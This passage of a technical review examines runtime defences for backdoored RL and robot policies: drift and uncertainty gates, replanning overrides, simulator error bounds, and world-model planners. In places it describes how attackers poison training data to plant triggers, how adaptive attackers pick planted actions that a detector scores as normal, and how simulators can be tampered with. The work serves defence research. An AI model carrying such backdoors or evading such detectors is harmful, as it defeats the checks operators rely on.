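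This case involved no backdoor, but a replanning override could make the same mistake. Even with an exact simulator, a planner that ranked candidates by average speed could prefer the one that blocks the ramp. Plan2Cleanse's planner also ranks candidates by the task's ordinary reward. For the trigger search, Chen and colleagues suggest adding signals for specific harms, such as a safety violation, and an operator could do the same for the planner. But this only works for harms that someone has anticipated. Yu and colleagues did not include Plan2Cleanse in their comparison, so its performance when rewards look normal is untested.

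### Small drift can still do harm

A drift score avoids this dependence on the reward, but unusual action probabilities are only an indirect sign of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the policy chooses insulin doses and the reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy's action probabilities stayed close to the original's, and it was only more likely to give slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

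A gate that checks each step's action probabilities could pass all of those doses. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar weakness in training when they penalised policies for departing from a safe base policy. In the glucose task, policies trained with penalties on action probabilities did not improve on the base policy. Penalties that also depended on the states the policy reached cut the loss on the true objective by about a third.

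Simulation can help here because a rollout predicts states as well as actions. But a short rollout scored on insulin cost would miss the insulin problem. The rollout would have to run long enough for the glucose level to change, and its score would have to include the patient's health.

### Clean baselines and attackers who know the detector

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard depends on its clean baseline and may need recalibration when the opponents or the policy change. They are less clear about which policy produces the clean runs. If the operator records the suspect policy with no trigger present, the baseline includes any distortion that the backdoor causes in normal play, and the gate can detect only the further change when the trigger appears. If the runs come from a separate clean policy, the operator could use that policy instead of the suspect one.

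Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe another gate that needs a clean environment but no simulator during deployment. They fit a Gaussian process, the kind of model used in Goodall's shield, to 20,000 episodes of normal behaviour. The gate then scores each step by the model's uncertainty about it, given the state, the action and the earlier steps. The model takes whole episodes as input, so the program completes the unfinished episode with endings from recorded runs and averages the uncertainty over many such completions. Because it takes the state into account, this gate could in principle detect a common action in the wrong situation, which BehaviorGuard's pooled averages cannot.

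Guo and Huang tested their gate on an attack that Yu and colleagues cite as an example of one with normal-looking rewards. The gate caught 75% of the backdoored steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, while wrongly flagging about 10% of normal steps. They tested only detection and did not replace any actions.

They also tested attackers who know the detector and choose planted actions that it would score as normal. In two robot contests, the backdoor began to work only after the attacker had poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual share. The policy then played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the uncertainty scores rose well above normal. This is encouraging evidence, but only for one detector against one way of evading it. Yu and colleagues leave the equivalent test, against attackers who minimise drift, to future work.

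A gate of either kind could also call a planner instead of using a stored action. The planner would choose a replacement action for the current state, so the defence would no longer depend on finding the trigger beforehand. At Guo and Huang's false-alarm rate, however, the planner would run on about one normal step in ten, far more often than Plan2Cleanse is designed for. None of the three teams tested this combination.

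## Does comparing candidates in the same simulator cancel its errors?

A planner needs a simulator to choose a replacement for the policy's action, and every simulator of a physical machine is somewhat inaccurate. Chen and colleagues argue that Plan2Cleanse can tolerate moderate inaccuracy because its rollouts are short and it only compares candidates with one another. They consider the comparison fair because the same simulator and reward formula score every candidate. They conclude that the method is compatible with an approximate simulator or a digital twin (a simulator that tracks one particular machine or network).

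They argue for this claim but don't test it. Their test environments are simulations, and they describe no run in which the planner's physics differed from the physics of the race. Two experiments come close to testing the claim, but both covered only the offline search, not the replanning. One added zero-mean random noise to the reward at every step, and the other removed every reward except a final +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The search still found triggers in both.

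The noise also left the simulated movement unchanged, so the simulator never predicted that a falling robot would stay upright. With sparse rewards, the planner would probably have failed even in a perfect simulator, because nearly every candidate would score zero with a five-step horizon and no reward until the end of the race.

### When the order of two candidates survives

Let $G_i$ be the return that candidate $i$ would really earn over the next $H$ steps, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the simulator's error for that candidate. The planner sees only the sum, $\hat{G}_i = G_i + \epsilon_i$. The difference between two scores is then

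$$\hat{G}_B - \hat{G}_A = (G_B - G_A) + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

Any error that both candidates share drops out of the last bracket. If B is really the better candidate, it still gets the higher score as long as

$$\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B < G_B - G_A.$$

The order is therefore safe whenever the two errors differ by less than the true gap, however large the errors are.

Suppose A would really earn 2 and B would earn 6, and an absolute check accepts only actions that score at least 5.

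| Simulator | Score of A | Score of B | Relative comparison picks | Absolute check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 6 | B | B |
| Errors of +10 and +10 | 12 | 16 | B | A and B |
| Errors of +5 and −1 | 7 | 5 | A | A and B |

The simulator that scores both candidates 10 points too high still ranks them correctly, but it makes the absolute check accept a bad action. If it scored both 10 points too low, the check would reject everything. The other simulator is never wrong by more than 5 points, but it makes the planner pick the worse candidate because its errors differ between the candidates.

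Comparing candidates in the same simulator has an advantage over a test like Bastani's recoverability check, but only against errors that are roughly the same for every candidate.

The same algebra limits how much a planner can lose. The chosen candidate has the highest score, so $\hat{G}_{\text{chosen}} \ge \hat{G}_{\text{best}}$, and rearranging gives

$$G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{chosen}} \le \epsilon_{\text{chosen}} - \epsilon_{\text{best}}.$$

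The loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates. *World Action Planner* (2026) proves a similar result for a robot planner that ranks predicted outcomes. That planner's loss is at most twice a term for the model's prediction error, plus any error in the ranking step. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the model overrates the chosen candidate and underrates the best one, each by the full prediction-error term.

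### How errors grow over a rollout

To bound these errors, assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the total-variation error of a simulated step, which is the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any event on the next step. If $e = 0.01$ and the simulator gives a 3% chance of a fall, the true chance is between 2% and 4%.

The planner knows the current state, so it gets the first reward right. The second reward depends on a state that the simulator had to predict, so its expected value can be wrong by up to $e$. The third depends on two predictions in a row and can be wrong by up to $2e$. Over $H$ steps the possible errors add up to

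$$0 + e + 2e + \dots + (H-1)e = e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

This formula gives $10e$ for the five-step rollouts of the robot races and $190e$ for the 20-step rollouts in Atari, so a rollout four times as long allows 19 times the error. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) proves a more general bound, whose model-error term reduces to this formula without discounting or a value estimate at the end of the rollout. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) also finds that the loss from a wrong model can grow with the square of the task's length.

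If the reward depends on the outcome of a step, such as the distance covered, the first simulated reward can be wrong too. The totals then rise to $15e$ and $210e$.

Two candidates can be wrong in opposite directions. Using the first pair of totals, the bound guarantees their order only if the true gap is larger than $20e$ at five steps or $380e$ at 20 steps. With $e = 0.01$, that is 0.2 points out of a possible 5, or 3.8 out of a possible 20. This supports the part of Chen and colleagues' argument that relies on short rollouts. (Atari's longer horizon is less of a concern, because the operator can normally simulate with the game program itself.)

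Total variation is a poor measure for deterministic physics, however. A simulator that places a robot's foot a micrometre too far forward predicts the wrong state with certainty, so $e$ equals 1 and the bound says nothing useful. What matters in such systems is whether small errors grow. Suppose each step adds a new position error of size $d$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $k$ steps the error can be as large as

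$$d\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With $L = 1$, this is $5d$ after five steps and $20d$ after 20. With $L = 1.5$ (an invented figure for a robot losing its balance), it is about $13d$ after five steps and $6{,}600d$ after 20. Short rollouts are therefore most valuable when the machine is unstable, which is also when the policy is most likely to need an override.

### Errors that depend on the action

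A short horizon keeps errors small, but they cancel only if they are also similar across candidates. Some errors are similar. For example, a simulator that leaves out a steady headwind overestimates a car's speed by about the same amount whatever the driver does for the next half second.

Errors in friction, by contrast, do not cancel, because they affect some candidates more than others. On a dry road, the car approaching the lorry could brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in 25 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, it would need 40. A simulator that assumes a dry road underestimates the stopping distance by 15 metres for the candidate that brakes to a stop, but is almost exactly right for one that coasts. The comparison therefore favours braking more than it should.

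Contact makes this worse because it is either present or absent. If one candidate lowers a humanoid's foot slightly further than another, the foot may touch the ground only in the first candidate's rollout, so only that candidate's score depends on the simulated contact force. An opponent that reacts to a sidestep but not to a step backwards has a similar effect.

Keeping the candidates close together doesn't automatically make their ranking more reliable. If returns and errors both vary smoothly with the action, halving the noise that Plan2Cleanse adds to the policy's output roughly halves both the differences between the candidates' errors and the true differences between their returns. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two, which stays about the same.

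*Do My Samples Help?* (2026) reports contrasting results from robot manipulation. In a pushing task and a balancing task, moderate errors in mass and friction had little effect at the planner's normal replanning rate. In a third task, the robot had to strike a puck so that it slid to a target. Very low and very high friction estimates made the puck stop short or overshoot, and the prediction error grew the longer the puck slid.

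A likely explanation is that a robot still pushing an object can correct a mistake at the next replan, but it can't correct the path of a puck it has already hit. Replanning may therefore correct some errors that the comparison doesn't cancel. An override that makes small balance corrections resembles the pushing task, while one that commits a robot to a jump, or a car to a gap in traffic, is more like the strike.

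The experimenters also tried simulating each candidate under a range of friction values, splitting a fixed number of simulations between candidates and friction values. This improved the puck results only slightly.

Even a simulator fault that applies to every candidate can cause larger errors for some than for others. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) tests a simulated two-joint arm whose planner uses the wrong inertia and ignores a lag in the motors. The standard planner, which blends many noisy control sequences and gives the best ones more weight, often came close to an obstacle or crossed its boundary. The lag was the same for all sequences, but a lag affects sequences that rely on a quick change of direction more than others. A modified planner stayed clear of the obstacle by becoming more cautious whenever its recent predictions had been wrong.

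Planning time causes another mismatch. *CLIS-MPPI* (2026) points out that a robot keeps executing its previous command while the planner computes, so by the time the new action arrives, the robot has left the state the simulation started from. This could affect the humanoid race, where simulating the physics alone may take longer than the time between actions. A torque that would have steadied the robot with its foot on the ground may do nothing, or make things worse, once the foot has lifted. *CLIS-MPPI* handles the delay by treating it as uncertainty about the starting state and running rollouts from several possible states.

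A simulator's errors may also be deliberate. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a simulator's developer can tamper with its dynamics. An operator who distrusts a supplied policy therefore has reason to check a supplied simulator too.

### Choosing the highest of 500 scores

The ranking condition covers two candidates. With hundreds of them, there is also selection bias, because the planner is more likely to pick a candidate if its simulated score is too high.

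Suppose that 500 candidates are equally good and that the simulator's errors for them are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of zero. The winner is no better than the others, but its score is on average about three standard deviations too high, as with returns that vary by chance. With 10 candidates it would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and with 100 about 2.5.

Picking the winner does no harm in this example, because all the candidates are equally good. But the winning score would badly mislead an operator who used it as an absolute check. The policy's own action would have only a one in 500 chance of winning, so once the gate opened, the planner would almost always override the policy even though there was nothing to gain.

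If the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let their true returns follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, and let the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If errors vary as much as true returns, half of the lead is real, and the planner gets about 71% of the improvement an exact simulator would give. If errors vary three times as much, only a tenth of the lead is real, and the planner gets about 32% of that improvement. Independent errors of this kind make the planner less useful, but its choice is still better on average than a random candidate. Independent errors are also the most favourable case for Chen and colleagues' claim.

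The problem gets much worse if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose one candidate in 200 exploits a flaw in the simulated contact forces and scores higher than any realistic movement could. Such a candidate would appear in about 5% of searches with 10 candidates and about 92% of searches with 500. The planner would choose it whenever it appeared, so simulating more candidates would make the override worse.

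Plan2Cleanse has some protection against this, because it samples once, close to the policy's output, and never samples again around its highest scorers.

### Using the same random events for every candidate

If a simulator includes random events, such as gusts of wind, some of the difference between two scores is luck. A planner can remove much of it with common random numbers, which means simulating the same gusts for every candidate. The variance of the difference between two scores is

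$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{G}_A - \hat{G}_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat{G}_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat{G}_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{G}_A, \hat{G}_B).$$

If each score has a standard deviation of 10 and the gusts are separate, the covariance is zero and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 14. If sharing the gusts gives the scores a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference drops to about 4.5. The planner would need ten times as many rollouts to get the same precision with separate gusts. The benefit usually shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the robots' postures diverge and a gust that steadies one may topple the other.

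Common random numbers remove sampling noise but leave the simulator's bias in place. If the simulated road has too much grip, that error is present under every sampled gust, so the planner overrates braking by the same amount as before, only more consistently. Averaging more rollouts doesn't remove this bias either.

Chen and colleagues don't mention common random numbers. The technique would make no difference in a deterministic simulator. It could help if the physics or the default opponent is random, because Plan2Cleanse runs only one rollout per candidate and keeps the highest score.

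### How far ahead to look with an inaccurate simulator

Shorter rollouts contain less simulator error but leave out more of the future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study this trade-off for a planner whose model comes from a limited amount of data. They control the horizon through the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes the planner look roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

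$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor of the real objective, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $n$ is the number of times each action was observed in each state. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible dynamics for a planner with discount factor $\gamma$.

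The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model. Increasing the effective horizon from five steps to 20 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 16.

The number of policies that could be best also grows as the planner looks further ahead. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies in total. If no two actions tie, only one of them can be best for a planner that considers only the immediate reward, but at least 256 can be for a very far-sighted planner. Having more policies to choose from makes the planner more likely to find one that looks good by chance in the data, which is the same selection bias applied to whole policies instead of single actions.

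Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems of this size, estimating each model from 5 to 50 short runs. An intermediate horizon could do better than the full one, and the best horizon tended to get longer with more data.

Their second term covers errors that shrink with more data. A hand-built physics engine with a wrong friction value has a fixed bias, so the exact formula doesn't apply, but the direction of the trade-off is the same.

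The bound by Sikchi and colleagues is closer to a planner with a fixed number of steps. Their method, LOOP, simulates $H$ steps in a learned model and then adds a learned estimate of the value of the final state. Its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\epsilon_v\right].$$

$C$ is the accumulated model error, $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from the planner's imperfect search, and $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the value estimate. Plan2Cleanse has no value estimate, so its $\epsilon_v$ is the largest value any state can have.

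With a discount factor of 0.99 and no value estimate, lengthening the rollout from five steps to 20 divides the value-error term by about 4.3 and multiplies the model-error term by about 4.6. Which change matters more depends on the simulator's accuracy. The bound can't be used to choose a horizon for Plan2Cleanse, because at both lengths the value-error term alone exceeds the largest possible loss.

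LOOP's experiments are more encouraging than its bound. Sikchi (2022) reports in *Improving RL with lookahead* that adding LOOP to two methods that learn from fixed datasets improved their scores on simulated walking tasks by 16% and 29% on average. The planner improved on the policies even though its simulator was learned and imperfect, but LOOP also had the advantage of a value estimate.

In these tests LOOP also ran several learned models and scored each candidate by its average predicted return minus a multiple of the standard deviation across models. This penalty addresses errors that differ between candidates, because it lowers the score of any candidate for which the models predict different returns. It can't detect an error that all the models share.

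Shortening the rollout reduces dependence on the simulator only if the value estimate at the end comes from another source. In the algorithm that Efroni and colleagues analyse, the stored value estimates come from the same inaccurate model as the lookahead. Their bound on the long-run loss from model error is then the same for every lookahead length, but the loss from other errors in the stored estimates falls as the lookahead gets longer.

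The best rollout length may also vary from moment to moment. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the horizon for each state according to how much model error accumulates around it. The method learned policies more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A planner for overrides could similarly look further ahead when a robot is in open space than when it is about to collide.

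Chen and colleagues found that gains in the Humanoid race levelled off at four steps. They didn't deliberately make the simulator inaccurate, so this result doesn't show which horizon would be best on a real robot.

### Experiments on predicted and actual rankings

The most direct way to test the ranking condition is to save a state, run every candidate from it in the true environment, and compare the resulting order with the order the simulator predicted. *MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several agents with a learned simulator, includes such a test. A frozen policy proposed eight candidates from each saved state, and the experimenters ran each one for eight steps. The simulator ordered pairs of candidates correctly between 58% and 74% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

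The same test measured normalised regret. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) defines this as the gap in return between the best candidate and the chosen one, divided by the range of returns in the pool. It is 0 for choosing the best candidate and 1 for choosing the worst. In the *MA-WAM* test, regret averaged 0.37 for choosing by simulation and 0.52 for choosing at random. So comparing candidates in an imperfect simulator helped, but it removed less than a third of the regret of a random choice.

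In many states, ranking makes no difference because the candidates all succeed or all fail. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports on 16 candidates at each of 48 states, and this happened in 42 of them. In the other six, keeping the four candidates with the highest learned value retained a successful one 67% of the time, compared with an expected 57% for four chosen at random. Six states are far too few to show a reliable advantage.

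Better rankings don't always produce better control. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tests two new ways of scoring candidates. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the planner's usual objective did, but neither increased the planner's success rate. On 64 candidates at each of 96 states, two versions of the first scorer reduced the regret of the top choice from 2.64 to 1.33 and 1.72. One possible reason the success rate didn't increase is that a planner generates its own candidates and may find new ones that the scorer overrates. Another is a lack of good candidates. In the 48 states that supplied the second scorer's training data, none of the 64 candidates would have succeeded.

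*Two Actions from One State* (2026) trains a learned simulator on the different results that actions produce from the same state, which is close to what a relative comparison needs. The experimenters executed 64 candidates from each of about 200 states in each of three tasks. Training improved the ranking of candidates in all three tasks when they measured it in the simulator's compressed representation. When they measured it by physical cost, the ranking improved in two tasks and got slightly worse in the third. So a simulator can get better at comparing its own predictions without getting better at choosing actions.

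All of these experiments use learned simulators, whose errors may be quite different from those of a physics engine with the wrong friction value.

There is more evidence from real robots on the related question of whether a simulator ranks whole policies correctly. *DREAM* (2026) compares several robot policies in reality and in a reconstructed simulation of the same scene. In all but one case, the simulated success rate was between 7 and 14 percentage points too low, and the simulation preserved the comparison between policies. This is close to a shared error, because the errors of two policies within that range can differ by at most 7 points. The simulation would therefore rank two such policies correctly if their real success rates differed by more than 7 points.

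*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranks two policies correctly in simulation in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, a task with a cup, their real success rates were 40% and 35%, but their simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulator underestimated the first policy by 2.5 points and overestimated the second by 38.75, which reversed their ranking.

Results also vary a lot with the task and the simulator. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that success rates in IsaacLab, a standard simulator, correlated with real results at 0.649 for pushing a block but only 0.237 for routing a rope. *BWM* (2026) compares six learned simulators on the same five policies and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986, though its ground truth is another simulator, not a real robot.

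*SimFoundry* (2026) explains the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how large the ranking mistakes are in real performance, as a correlation does not. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, then averages these gaps over all policies. In the IsaacLab tests, the average was 0.270 for the rope and 0.196 for the block, or 27 and 19.6 percentage points if the scores are success rates.

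It is unclear whether single actions would be easier or harder to rank than whole policies. Small variations on one action may have almost the same return, whereas policies' success rates can differ by tens of percentage points and are averaged over many attempts. But simulator errors have far less time to accumulate in a five-step rollout than over a whole task.

### The missing test

None of these experiments involves a backdoored policy or the Plan2Cleanse planner. Testing the tolerance claim directly would be fairly simple, because it only requires two copies of the simulator. The planner would use the standard copy, and the other, with different physics, would stand in for the real robot.

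1. Run races in the second copy with an opponent that performs the trigger. Each time the gate opens, save the complete state, including the policy's memory.
2. Generate 500 candidates from each saved state. Let the planner score them in its own copy as usual.
3. Execute the same candidates in the second copy to find out what each would really earn, both over the planner's five steps and over a longer period, such as 100 steps.
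4. Repeat this with the robot's mass 10%, 20% and 40% too high or too low, with friction halved and doubled, and with commands that take effect one, two or three steps late. Change one of these at a time before combining them.
5. Count the reversed choices, meaning the cases in which the planner's winner really earns less than the policy's own action would have.

Counting every change of winner would exaggerate the problem, because a tiny error can swap two nearly identical candidates without lowering the return. The test should therefore also measure how much return each wrong choice loses, and compare the planner with a random choice from the same 500 candidates. With 1,000 saved states and a reversal rate of about 5%, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.7 percentage points. Separating states with and without contact between the robots would show whether the reversals happen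 where action-dependent errors are most likely.

The experimenters would also need win rates over whole races in the altered physics, for both the defended and the undefended policy. Replanning might correct a bad choice one step later, as it seems to have done in the pushing task. But an error in the mass is present at every step, so the planner might repeat the same mistake each time it replans.

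## Frozen robot policies corrected with learned world models

Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator of the machine, but many robot tasks have no accurate simulator. For example, a robot arm may have to open a cloth lid or grasp a wine bottle using only camera images. A planner for such a robot can instead use a world model trained on recorded camera images and robot actions.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, use a world model only to decide when a robot needs help. Their program simulates 200 futures, each ten steps long, and calls a person if those futures look unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, replace the person with a planner. The planner takes over for a few actions, tries to bring the robot back to a state from which the policy can finish the task, and then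 returns control.

### A gate that measures progress

The main policy in these tests was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Like Chen and colleagues, Crosby and colleagues assume that the operator can query the policy but not look inside it. For each task they recorded 200 attempts by the policy and labelled each one a success or a failure. They then trained a value function on these recordings to estimate how close the policy is to finishing the task if it keeps control:

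$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma \min\{\,l(s),\, V(s')\,\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $l(s)$ is −1 at the end of a successful attempt and +1 everywhere else, so lower values are better. A state from which the policy is certain to finish in $k$ more steps has value $1 - 2\gamma^{k+1}$, and a state from which it never finishes has value 1. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, certain success ten steps away gives −0.79, and a 50% chance of that success gives about 0.1.

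The value is 0.28 when success is certain but 100 steps away, so a high value can also mean the policy has only just started. The gate therefore uses a threshold that falls during the attempt, from almost 1 at the first frame to 0.5 at frame 60 and nearly 0 by frame 120. To reduce noise, it averages five value networks and then averages the result over the last three frames. The planner takes over when this smoothed value is above the threshold.

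Unlike the gate in Plan2Cleanse, this one doesn't need a record of triggers. However, its value function describes the policy as it behaved in the recordings. If a backdoor stayed dormant in all 200 attempts, the value after the trigger could be much too optimistic, and the gate might open only once the robot had reached a state that resembled an ordinary failure. (This is an inference, because Crosby and colleagues didn't test a backdoored policy.)

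### Searching near the policy's own actions

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which draws a set of candidates from a bell curve, scores them, fits a new bell curve to the best few, and repeats. Plan2Cleanse samples only once per override.

1. The planner asked the policy once for its next ten actions.
2. It drew candidates by adding random variations to those ten actions.
3. The world model predicted the ten states that would follow from each candidate.
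4. The planner added up the values of those states, using the average of the five value networks: $J = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \bar{V}(\hat{s}_i)$. The lowest total was the best.
5. It fitted a new bell curve to the best candidates and repeated steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. The robot executed the first five actions of the best candidate, and the gate then decided whether the policy could continue or the planner had to act again.

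These rollouts use the value function instead of a tail policy. It estimates how well the original policy would do from each imagined state, so the planner doesn't have to plan through to the end of the task.

The planner's random variations are more structured than the independent noise in Plan2Cleanse. Ten actions with six components each make 60 numbers. Crosby and colleagues measured how these numbers vary together in recorded movements and found that 13 patterns account for 98% of the variation. The planner adds random amounts of those patterns, so every candidate is a coordinated movement over ten steps, which independent noise rarely produces. The planner can change how the hand moves, but it leaves the gripper command as the policy chose it, so it can't directly change when the hand closes.

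### How a planner exploits a world model's errors

Crosby and colleagues keep the candidates plausible because a world model is most accurate for actions like those in its training data. For unusual actions, its predictions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and selecting the best-scoring candidates tends to favor the overly optimistic ones, which researchers call exploiting the model. The cross-entropy method worsens this selection bias by drawing more candidates near those selected.

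Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of longer search by executing the planner's current plan after every round. In one task, where a simulated agent has to get through a door into the next room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that the planner solved in at least one round.

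Some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the recorded range raised the success rate from 39% to 52%. The same limit didn't help when a robot arm had to move a cube, because only 3% of its actions were out of range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. This is a reason to restrict whole movements, as Crosby's 13 patterns do, as well as single actions.

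Tian and colleagues found that the predicted distance to the goal was about as small for failed plans as for successful ones, so it gave almost no warning of failure. They added a second network that infers which movement would connect successive predicted states, and the planner penalises any candidate whose planned actions don't match. With this check, success in the door task rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer in any of their tests. Not every planner needed the check. In six of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems solved along the way.

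*Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for starting near familiar actions. It proves that a model's error on a planner's first candidates is at most its error on its training actions plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between those candidates and the training actions. The bound covers only one prediction step and no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining its candidates. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that, in a simulated maze, extra optimisation during refinement mostly improved the predicted score rather than the executed result.

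More search can also help, though. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, a larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% in Push-T, a task where a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, explain when to expect each result. They took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the planner's score ranked that solution above every candidate the planner had recorded. If it did, the search had missed a good plan; otherwise, the planner had scored a bad plan at least as well as a good one.

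In Push-T, 17 of 20 failures in development tests were missed plans. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures of one world model came from the score. A successful plan scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time on states the robot really reached, but only 54% of the time, close to guessing, on predicted states. Searching four times as many candidates increased the number of solved tasks in Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, but in Meta-World it went from 45 to 43 out of 112.

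Starting the Meta-World search from recorded demonstrations, with the same number of candidates, raised the number of solved tasks from 45 to 88. This is good evidence for keeping candidates close to familiar behaviour. However, Jia and colleagues picked demonstrations that suited the start and goal of each task. Crosby's planner, like Plan2Cleanse's, instead starts from the actions the failing policy proposes, and there may be no good action near those.

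### Rescued and broken attempts

Crosby and colleagues ran their main test on LIBERO-Goal, ten simulated tasks on a kitchen table. The π0.5 policy normally succeeds in 98% of attempts, which leaves little to correct, so they moved the arm and objects from their usual starting positions until the average success rate fell to 72.6%. The override raised it to 81.5%.

They ran 300 attempts per task with and without the override, using the same starting positions and random seeds. The two attempts in each pair were identical until the planner first took over, so any difference in the result came from the override. With the override, 369 attempts succeeded that would otherwise have failed, and 102 failed that would otherwise have succeeded.

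The gate opened in 94% of the attempts that would have failed and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. These figures imply that the planner rescued a little under half of the failures that the gate caught and caused a failure in about 29% of the false alarms. If the same proportions held elsewhere, the override would cause more failures than it prevented for any policy that failed in fewer than about 9% of attempts. This threshold is rough, because false alarms seem to be rarer when the policy is good. When the task was to turn on a stove, the policy succeeded 98% of the time and the gate opened in 5 of 300 attempts. The planner rescued one of these and caused no failures.

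The largest gain, 27 points, came in a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy often opened the wrong drawer, and in one attempt it then put a bowl inside, which was not part of the task. A shield such as Bastani's would not have intervened, because nothing unsafe was happening. The override made only one task worse, by one point. In that task, the robot had to put a wine bottle on top of the cabinet, and the world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the real attempt knocked the bottle over.

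On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues compared the override with other ways of using the recordings. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Policy alone | Override | LatentSafe | IQL | TD3+BC | Filtered-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 66.7 | 93.7 | 66.3 | 42.7 | 56.3 | 81.0 |
| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 57.0 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 34.3 | 7.3 | 75.3 |
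| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 84.3 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 60.0 | 89.3 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 53.0 | 73.7 | 28.7 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 67.0 |
| Average | 65.2 | 80.9 | 59.2 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 78.2 |

IQL and TD3+BC use the recordings to train a new policy that replaces the old one, and both did much worse than the original. Two hundred attempts by a nearly deterministic policy contain few examples of what happens when the robot acts differently. Keeping a competent policy and correcting it occasionally avoids this problem. LatentSafe also intervenes only occasionally, but its backup controller learned to stay in states from which the goal is reachable, which helps little once the robot has left them. In the bottle-and-rack task, it rescued 7 attempts and caused 80 to fail.

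Filtered-BC retrains all 3.3 billion of the policy's parameters on the policy's own successful attempts, so it needs access to the weights. It did about as well as the override on average. Adding the override to the retrained policy raised the average only from 78.2% to 79.8%. Performance rose 14 points on the middle-drawer task but fell 9 points on the task with the bowl in the drawer. The gate caught about as many failures on the bowl task as before, so Crosby and colleagues attribute the drop to the world model.

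They also removed or replaced parts of the system on the same four tasks.

| Change | Effect on average success (points) |
|---|---|
| A different value function, trained to predict progress through the attempt | −13.1 |
| A fixed threshold of zero | −8.5 |
| One value network instead of five | −8.3 |
| Generic smooth noise instead of the 13 recorded patterns | −4.7 |
| No averaging over recent frames | −4.3 |
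| Replanning after two actions instead of five | −1.3 |

There were five fewer successes in 400 attempts after the last change, which could be chance. The value function matters most. With it replaced, the override turned 152 failures into successes instead of 211, and 120 successes into failures instead of 38. The average was then only 2.6 points above that of the policy on its own.

The five value networks all use the same world model, so averaging their estimates reduces errors in the score but can't reveal a wrong prediction by the world model. LOOP can sometimes reveal one because it compares several world models. Crosby and colleagues say that their sampling reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The two main causes of failure they list are prediction errors that build up over a rollout and a gate that opens when the policy would have succeeded.

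### Failure with an exact simulator

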